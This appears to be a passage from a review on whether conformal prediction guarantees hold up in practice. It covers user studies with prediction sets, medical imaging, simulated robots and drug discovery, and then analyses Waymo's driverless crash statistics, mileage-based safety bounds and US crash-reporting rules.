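A second large experiment had less favourable results. In *Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling* (Zhang, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues, 2024), 600 people each labelled 16 photographs from ImageNet, which has a thousand categories. They saw either no prediction, the model's first choice, its ten most probable answers, or a conformal set with a 95% coverage target. The first-choice and top-ten displays included the model's probabilities. Four of the photographs were ordinary, and the other twelve had heavy blur, snow or frost added.

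People shown conformal sets were less accurate than people shown the model's top answers on the ordinary photographs, but more accurate on the damaged ones. The model's first choice was often wrong on the damaged photographs, while the conformal sets grew larger and still usually contained the correct label, even though the damage meant the guarantee no longer applied.

The two experiments differ in ways that could explain the disagreement. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, the top ten answers contained the correct label for 97.9% of ordinary photographs, more than the 95% target for the conformal sets, whereas Cresswell and colleagues matched the coverage of their lists and sets. Sets can also become very long with a thousand categories, and about 5% of ordinary photographs had sets of more than 100 labels. Zhang and colleagues also chose the photographs so that larger and smaller sets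 were equally common at each level of difficulty, which is not the mix a user would normally see.

Participants were also willing to pay about the same for each kind of display and, if anything, undervalued the conformal sets. Users' preferences may therefore be a poor guide to which display helps them most.

### Requiring an answer from the set

In both experiments, people could ignore the prediction set. *Designing Decision Support Systems Using Counterfactual Prediction Sets* (Straitouri and Rodriguez, 2023) compared this approach with a strict version that accepts only answers from the set. The strict version gave better results in a large study, and smaller sets made participants more likely to answer correctly.

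Under the strict rule, a person can't be right if the set leaves out the true answer. Suppose a pathologist identifies 93% of patches correctly without help. If she must choose from sets with 90% coverage, her accuracy can't exceed 90%. The coverage target therefore has to be higher than the accuracy of the people who use the sets, but raising it makes the sets larger. Even when average accuracy improves, the rule will cause some errors that the same person would not have made alone. *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets* (2024) deals with limiting this harm in strict systems. A hospital would probably have to let doctors overrule the set, and the results for the strict version would then not apply.

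Hullman, Wu and colleagues (2025) give a more general reason for caution in *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making*. They argue that the value of prediction sets is still hard to establish because it is unclear how coverage relates to what decision makers want. For example, a doctor might order a biopsy whenever the chance of cancer is above 5%. A set containing both "benign" and "malignant" could mean a 50% chance of cancer or an 8% chance, and a set containing only "benign" does not ensure that the chance is below 5%. With a well-calibrated probability, the doctor could compare the chance of cancer directly with the 5% threshold.

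### Experiments with doctors

As of October 2026, there appears to be no published clinical trial or reader study in which radiologists, pathologists or dermatologists diagnosed cases with and without conformal prediction sets. An unpublished trial may be under way.

The nearest studies compare the sets with doctors' labels. A conference abstract in the Digital Pathology Association's *PV26 Schedule of Events* (2026) describes a research tool for skin pathology. In 56 cases where pathologists had split three to two over the diagnosis, the tool's sets included 64% of the minority's labels. This suggests that the sets reflect real disagreement among experts, but according to the abstract, real-world deployments are needed to learn how the sets affect a pathologist's work. *Validation of conformal prediction in cervical atypia classification* reports less encouraging results. Three conformal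 methods reliably included the true class of cervical cell images but often added classes that the experts considered unlikely.

The results for online participants may not carry over to doctors. Cresswell and colleagues showed participants the correct answer after every trial, which gave them a chance to learn when to trust the sets. A radiologist may wait months to find out whether a diagnosis was right, or never find out. Doctors also know more than the participants did, so they have less to gain from a list of suggestions but may be better at rejecting bad ones.

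Researchers would need roughly 2,000 independent readings with the sets and 2,000 without to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in accuracy from 85% to 88%. Twenty pathologists could supply these if each read 100 slides under each condition, although the study would need more readings if the pathologists differed greatly. Measuring whether patients live longer would take far more patients and years of follow-up.

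### Vehicles and robots

For vehicles, the equivalent experiment would run a physical car or robot with conformal safety margins and compare its failure rate with the guaranteed one. The success rates of the conformal planners described earlier come from simulation, although Kumar and colleagues mounted the computer for their method on a small wheeled robot. Computing the learned margins took less than 5 milliseconds per prediction on an ordinary processor, and the computer drew less than 30 watts. These measurements show that the method is fast enough and uses little enough power for a robot, but they don't show how often the robot would hit something.

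The success rate of 91.5% comes from 1,250 simulated trials of each method. Kumar and colleagues added sensor faults at rates taken from earlier research. For example, the laser scanner missed 18.8% of glass surfaces, and the robot's estimate of its own position drifted with a standard deviation of half a metre. A real building may have more glass, or floors that make the wheels slip, and calibration on simulated trials does not account for such differences.

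A physical test could still be fairly small if the promised failure rate is high. To show with 95% confidence that a robot fails in at most 5% of its runs, researchers need 59 runs without a failure. Ten or more failures in 100 runs would give them good reason to doubt the promised rate, because a robot with a true failure rate of 5% fails that often less than 3% of the time. They would also need to recalibrate between batches of runs, because the usual guarantee holds only on average over calibration sets.

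The table compares the prospective evidence from these studies.

| Field | Decision that used the conformal method | Outcome that followed | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug discovery | Which compounds to dock | 2 of 31 compounds bound to one receptor, and 1 of 45 bound to two | No comparison group of compounds |
| Human decisions | Which answer to give | Higher accuracy than with no help on three tasks, but lower accuracy than with top-ten lists on ordinary photographs | Participants were not doctors |
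| Vehicles and robots | How much distance to keep from obstacles | Fewer failures in simulation | Real sensors and surroundings may differ |

Chemists have done the most to observe the outcome they care about, probably because a wrong prediction costs them only a compound and an assay. The experiments on human decisions have the strongest design, since random assignment lets researchers identify what caused the difference.

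### How decisions change the data

Acting on predictions can break the exchangeability that the guarantee depends on. In chemistry, this happens because predictions influence which compounds are tested, even though they don't change how well a compound binds. Compounds whose activity the model overestimates are more likely to rank near the top and be tested, so errors among the tested compounds differ from errors in the library as a whole.

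Laghuvarapu and colleagues point out that the relation between a molecule and its properties usually stays the same under comparable experimental conditions, so reweighting can in principle correct for selection. But it can't do so if a laboratory tests only its top-ranked compounds, because the others then have no chance of entering the calibration set. If the laboratory used 10 of every 100 assays to test compounds drawn at random from the library, those ten would be just enough for a 90% conformal interval, and after ten rounds it would have 100 randomly drawn compounds. The guarantee would apply to the library as a whole, not specifically to the top-ranked compounds.

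The problem is worse with people, because they react to the vehicle. Yang and colleagues assume that obstacles ignore the vehicle, and state that this assumption prevents a distribution shift. Suppose pedestrians stay within 0.5 metres of their predicted positions 95% of the time when vehicles keep well away from them. A planner that relies on this margin may pass much closer. Some pedestrians then step aside, and the prediction error might exceed 0.5 metres in 15% of cases. The developer can record new runs with the new planner and widen the margin, but the vehicle will then drive differently and pedestrians will react to that. There is no guarantee that the margin will settle after a few rounds of this.

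Prediction sets can influence the labels that a hospital uses to check them. Participants in the trial by Cresswell and colleagues chose an answer from the conformal set 92% to 99% of the time. Suppose that coverage for the tissue classifier has dropped to 85%, and that pathologists see each set before they record a diagnosis. Suppose also that when the set omits the correct type, they notice two times out of three and otherwise pick a wrong type from the set. The recorded diagnosis then lies in the set in 90% of cases, so the hospital concludes that the system still meets its 90% target. Recalibrating on these diagnoses would barely change the threshold.

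To avoid this, pathologists can label a random sample of patches before they see the sets. The sample has to include patches for which the system gave a single answer. Otherwise, the hospital has no labels for the cases in which nobody checked the system's answer.

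## Records from practice: software, regulation and road mileage

Companies seldom publish how they use a prediction method in their daily work. They could be using any method whose software is publicly available, but routine use is documented only when an organisation reports making real decisions with the method.

### Software for drug discovery

The team that runs ChEMBL, a public database of assay results, also maintains a tool that predicts which proteins a drug molecule binds to. In its 2019 post *Target prediction, QSAR and conformal prediction*, the team wrote that it had updated the tool with every database release since 2014 and that a successor was coming. The team introduced conformal prediction as closely related work. The post is evidence that there was interest in conformal prediction in 2019, but not that chemists relied on conformal models.

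The public model service of SciLifeLab, a Swedish research centre, lists a conformal model from a 2018 study. A chemist enters a molecule's structure and gets p-values that help to judge whether the molecule binds to proteins other than its intended target. The listing doesn't show whether anyone bases decisions on the model.

CPSign, a program that trains conformal models directly on chemical structures, has a more direct claim to routine use, because its developers report that multiple organisations use it in production. This self-report does not show how those organisations act on the predictions or whether coverage holds on their new compounds.

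Merck researchers published a comparison of methods that evaluated conformal intervals on 38 data sets, but it does not record which compounds the company tested because of those intervals. A company could produce such a record cheaply by saving each prediction before the assay and publishing the measured coverage each month.

### Medical devices

Software that interprets medical images counts as a medical device, regulated by the Food and Drug Administration in the United States and under the Medical Device Regulation in the European Union. According to Kladny and colleagues, regulators in both places rely on standards and guidance that stress continuous monitoring, transparency and interpretable outputs, particularly for models that change after release. They add that FUTURE-AI, a consensus guideline for AI in healthcare, explicitly recommends calibrated uncertainty.

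Calibrated uncertainty usually means that a model's probabilities match frequencies. If the tissue classifier gives each of 1,000 patches an 80% chance of being tumour, about 800 should be tumour. A conformal set with 90% coverage does not give a probability for each tissue type in it, so a manufacturer that supplied only sets might not satisfy a reader who expects probabilities.

The emphasis on changing models matters for conformal prediction because each threshold is calibrated for one version of a network. After an update, the manufacturer has to recalibrate. This requires no new labels if the old calibration patches were not used in training.

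For medical applications, Kladny and colleagues cite only research papers, on tissue slides, skin images, retinal blood vessels and radiology reports. They name no authorised product that uses conformal prediction, and none of the imaging studies described earlier documents its use in routine care. A manufacturer could still be using it without having said so publicly.

### How many miles without a death

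Driverless taxis have a much longer public record. It concerns the whole vehicle and uses older statistics than conformal prediction.

Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety* (2016), a study from the RAND Corporation, applied the zero-failure bound to driving, with each mile as a trial. Crashes in the United States killed 32,719 people in 2013, or 1.09 per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that its death rate is no higher, a fleet must drive

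n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − 0.0000000109) ≈ 275 million miles

without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years. Injuries are far more common, at 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, so the same formula requires only about 3.9 million miles without one.

If a fleet does have deaths, estimating its death rate precisely takes many more miles. Kalra and Paddock calculate that researchers would have to observe about (1.96/0.2)² = 96 deaths to estimate the rate to within 20%. At the human death rate, that would take 8.8 billion miles, or some 400 years for the same hundred cars.

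"Driving to Safety" (2016) concluded that developers could not demonstrate safety by test-driving before release. Google's fleet had covered about 1.3 million miles by then. Its successor, Waymo, reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver up to June 2026. Those miles come from the cities where Waymo runs a taxi service, so they don't contradict the conclusion about testing before release.

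The total is very close to 275 million, but the record includes a death. According to *Data*, a 2026 news article about Waymo's record in Phoenix, a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo car in September 2025, fell into the road and died after another car hit him. The human death rate includes everyone killed, whoever was at fault, so a consistent comparison has to include this death.

One death raises the requirement from 275 million miles to about 435 million, and two raise it to about 578 million. One death in 271.3 million miles gives an upper bound of 1.75 deaths per 100 million miles, well above the human rate of 1.09. A fleet as dangerous as the average American driver would have about three deaths on average over this distance, and about a 20% chance of having at most one. Waymo says it has too few miles to compare fatal crashes separately.

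The national death rate is also an imperfect benchmark for a city taxi service, because it includes motorways, country roads, lorries and motorcycles.

### Crashes that the mileage can bound

Waymo compares its crash rates with human crash rates from police records in the same areas, counting crashes regardless of who caused them. It uses exact Poisson intervals for the rates and a Clopper-Pearson method for the percentage reductions. The table gives approximate counts worked out from the published figures, with exact Poisson intervals that treat the human rate as known.

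| Outcome, up to June 2026 | Waymo vehicles in crashes | Expected at the human rate | Reduction (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% (79% to 85%) |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% (77% to 85%) |
| Injury in a crash with a pedestrian | 7 | 93 | 93% (85% to 97%) |
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% (85% to 99%) |

Chance is a very unlikely explanation for differences this large, but the intervals don't account for errors in the human rate. Waymo assumes that police records miss 32% of human injury crashes and raises the benchmark accordingly. Without this correction, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74%. For serious injuries, Waymo depends on police reports and marks a crash as "unknown" if it can't obtain one in time, so a few late reports could noticeably change a count of three.

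The right benchmark for a fleet's crash rate is the number of crashed vehicles per mile, because a fleet's record counts each of its vehicles that crashes. In 2022, American drivers had about 5.9 million police-reported crashes involving 10.5 million vehicles, which is 1.9 crashes or 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. Comparing a fleet with the rate of 1.9 would make it look nearly twice as dangerous as it is.

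An independent study found a smaller but still large reduction. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) describes the study, which covered crashes from 2021 to 2024. The researchers read the crash reports and judged which crashes a person would typically have reported to the police. They counted 64 for Waymo in about 50 million driverless miles. Smart Cities Dive reports rates of 1.28 per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers, a reduction of 68%. Accounting for counting error alone, the interval for this reduction is about 60% to 76%.

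This interval leaves out the uncertainty from judging which crashes to count. But Waymo would have matched the human rate only if the researchers had counted about 203 crashes instead of 64, so moderate disagreement over individual cases wouldn't reverse the result. The study, *Rise of the machines*, found that Waymo's cars rear-ended other vehicles 91% less often than human drivers did, but were rear-ended only 40% less often.

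Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) reports that critics also object to comparing Waymo with the average human-driven fleet. That fleet includes old cars and distracted drivers, so they say the comparison mostly demonstrates the value of automatic emergency braking. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) describes a fairer test, a study of insurance claims over 25.3 million Waymo miles that also used a benchmark of recent cars with modern driver assistance. Waymo had 86% fewer property-damage claims and 90% fewer bodily-injury claims than these cars, only slightly smaller reductions than against all drivers. The insurer Swiss Re carried out the study with Waymo, so it is not independent.

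Crash rates leave out other problems. According to Infobae, Phil Koopman, a safety researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, argues that aggregate dashboards can serve as publicity that plays down unusual failures, traffic jams and minor incidents.

### Pooling different cities

The three crashes with serious injuries or deaths all happened in two of Waymo's five areas. The next table gives the 95% upper confidence bound for each area, calculated from the published mileage and crash rates.

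| Area | Million miles | Serious crashes | Upper bound per million miles | Human rate per million miles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 92.1 | 1 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| San Francisco | 82.4 | 2 | 0.08 | 0.39 |
| Los Angeles | 67.1 | 0 | 0.04 | 0.15 |
| Austin | 21.1 | 0 | 0.14 | 0.17 |
| Atlanta | 8.6 | 0 | 0.35 | 0.22 |

Waymo's page lists a 100% reduction in serious crashes in Atlanta, but the upper bound on its crash rate there is higher than the human rate. Human drivers would have about two serious crashes on average over that distance, and would have none about 15% of the time. The evidence for Atlanta comes mostly from the other cities, and it applies only if the cars drive about as well in Atlanta as they do in those cities.

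Waymo (2025) left Atlanta and Mountain View out of its pooled results because Waymo had driven too few miles there. This is reasonable because the rule doesn't depend on how many crashes happened in a city, whereas excluding a city after seeing its crashes would bias the result.

A pooled percentage also depends on where the cars drive. Waymo had 90% fewer injury crashes than human drivers in San Francisco and 65% fewer in Los Angeles. If the company drove most of its new miles in Los Angeles, the pooled reduction would fall even if the reduction in each city stayed the same.

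The choice of benchmark can change the result a lot, even within a single city. The IIHS study found only 35% fewer crashes in San Francisco, but it also counted less severe crashes and covered earlier years. Waymo also weights the human rate towards the parts of each city where its cars drive most, and busy areas usually have more crashes. These differences may explain much of the gap between the two figures.

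The comparison covers surface streets, and Waymo's current cities get little or no snow. The comparison therefore can't bound the crash rate on motorways or in snow. In May 2026, Waymo paused its motorway service in Phoenix and other cities to improve how its cars handle construction sites.

### Pooling different software versions

A software update raises the same problem as training a new version of the tissue classifier. The crash record covers only the versions that drove those miles, and the next version may drive differently.

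Suppose a new version has driven 20 million of the 271 million miles, and its injury-crash rate is double the old rate of 0.67 per million miles. It would have about 27 such crashes instead of 13, but the pooled rate would rise only to 0.72. Someone who looked at the new version separately would probably notice the increase. This wouldn't work for serious crashes, because even a version with ten times the fleet's average rate would be expected to have only about two in 20 million miles.

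No single software version is likely to drive enough miles to bound its death rate. Waymo drove roughly 92 million miles in its four older areas in the first half of 2026. At that pace, one version would need about a year and a half to drive 275 million miles without a death, and any substantial update before then would restart the count.

Waymo replies that studies of earlier safety technology also pooled several versions, and even several manufacturers, and that splitting the data would make differences harder to detect. Both points are correct, and the average for its whole fleet is meaningful. Waymo uses separate tests before release to decide whether a new version is safe enough, and the crash record as a check afterwards. The record is stronger evidence for the next version if that version is similar to earlier ones, but mileage alone can't show how similar they are.

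### What the rules ask for

Since 2021, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration has required companies to report crashes involving automated driving systems. It issued the order mainly to track defects and enforce recalls. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety points out that companies don't have to report how many miles they drive, or whether a person was behind the wheel. Waymo publishes its driverless mileage, but the other companies do not, so outsiders can't calculate their crash rates.

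Without mileage data, researchers can still compare the kinds of crashes each fleet has. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) does this for every company that files reports, but acknowledges that the method cannot measure crash rates. If half of one fleet's crashes happen at junctions, the fleet may be bad at junctions or very good at avoiding other crashes.

The raw number of reports can also mislead. Infobae gives 797 reported Waymo crashes over six months, under a definition that covers any physical contact with a vehicle, person or property. In 41% of the vehicle crashes that Waymo has reported under the order, the collision changed the vehicles' speed by less than one mile per hour. A 2025 amendment raised the threshold for reporting minor damage, so a later fall in reports does not necessarily mean that the cars became safer. IIHS considers the present system too weak for continuous monitoring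 of a large expansion, and the researchers who conducted its study call their method of reading each report unsustainable as fleets grow.

Researchers have also agreed on a checklist, called RAVE, for comparing automated and human driving. Waymo says it is becoming an international standard. It recommends, for example, reporting crashes per mile instead of miles per crash. The checklist makes comparisons fairer but doesn't determine how low a crash rate has to be.

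He and colleagues argue for setting such a limit and proving that the remaining risk is below it. For vehicles, they cite a crash rate of 5 in 10 million "per population", which half the respondents in a survey would accept. They don't state the period, so nobody can convert this figure into a number of miles. The other limits they cite require very different amounts of testing. A robot that handles objects would have to handle about 30,000 items without a failure to demonstrate, at 95% confidence, a limit of one failure per 10,000. That takes less than four days of continuous work at ten seconds per item. The limit for aircraft is one failure per billion flight hours, which would take about three billion hours without a failure to demonstrate at the same confidence.
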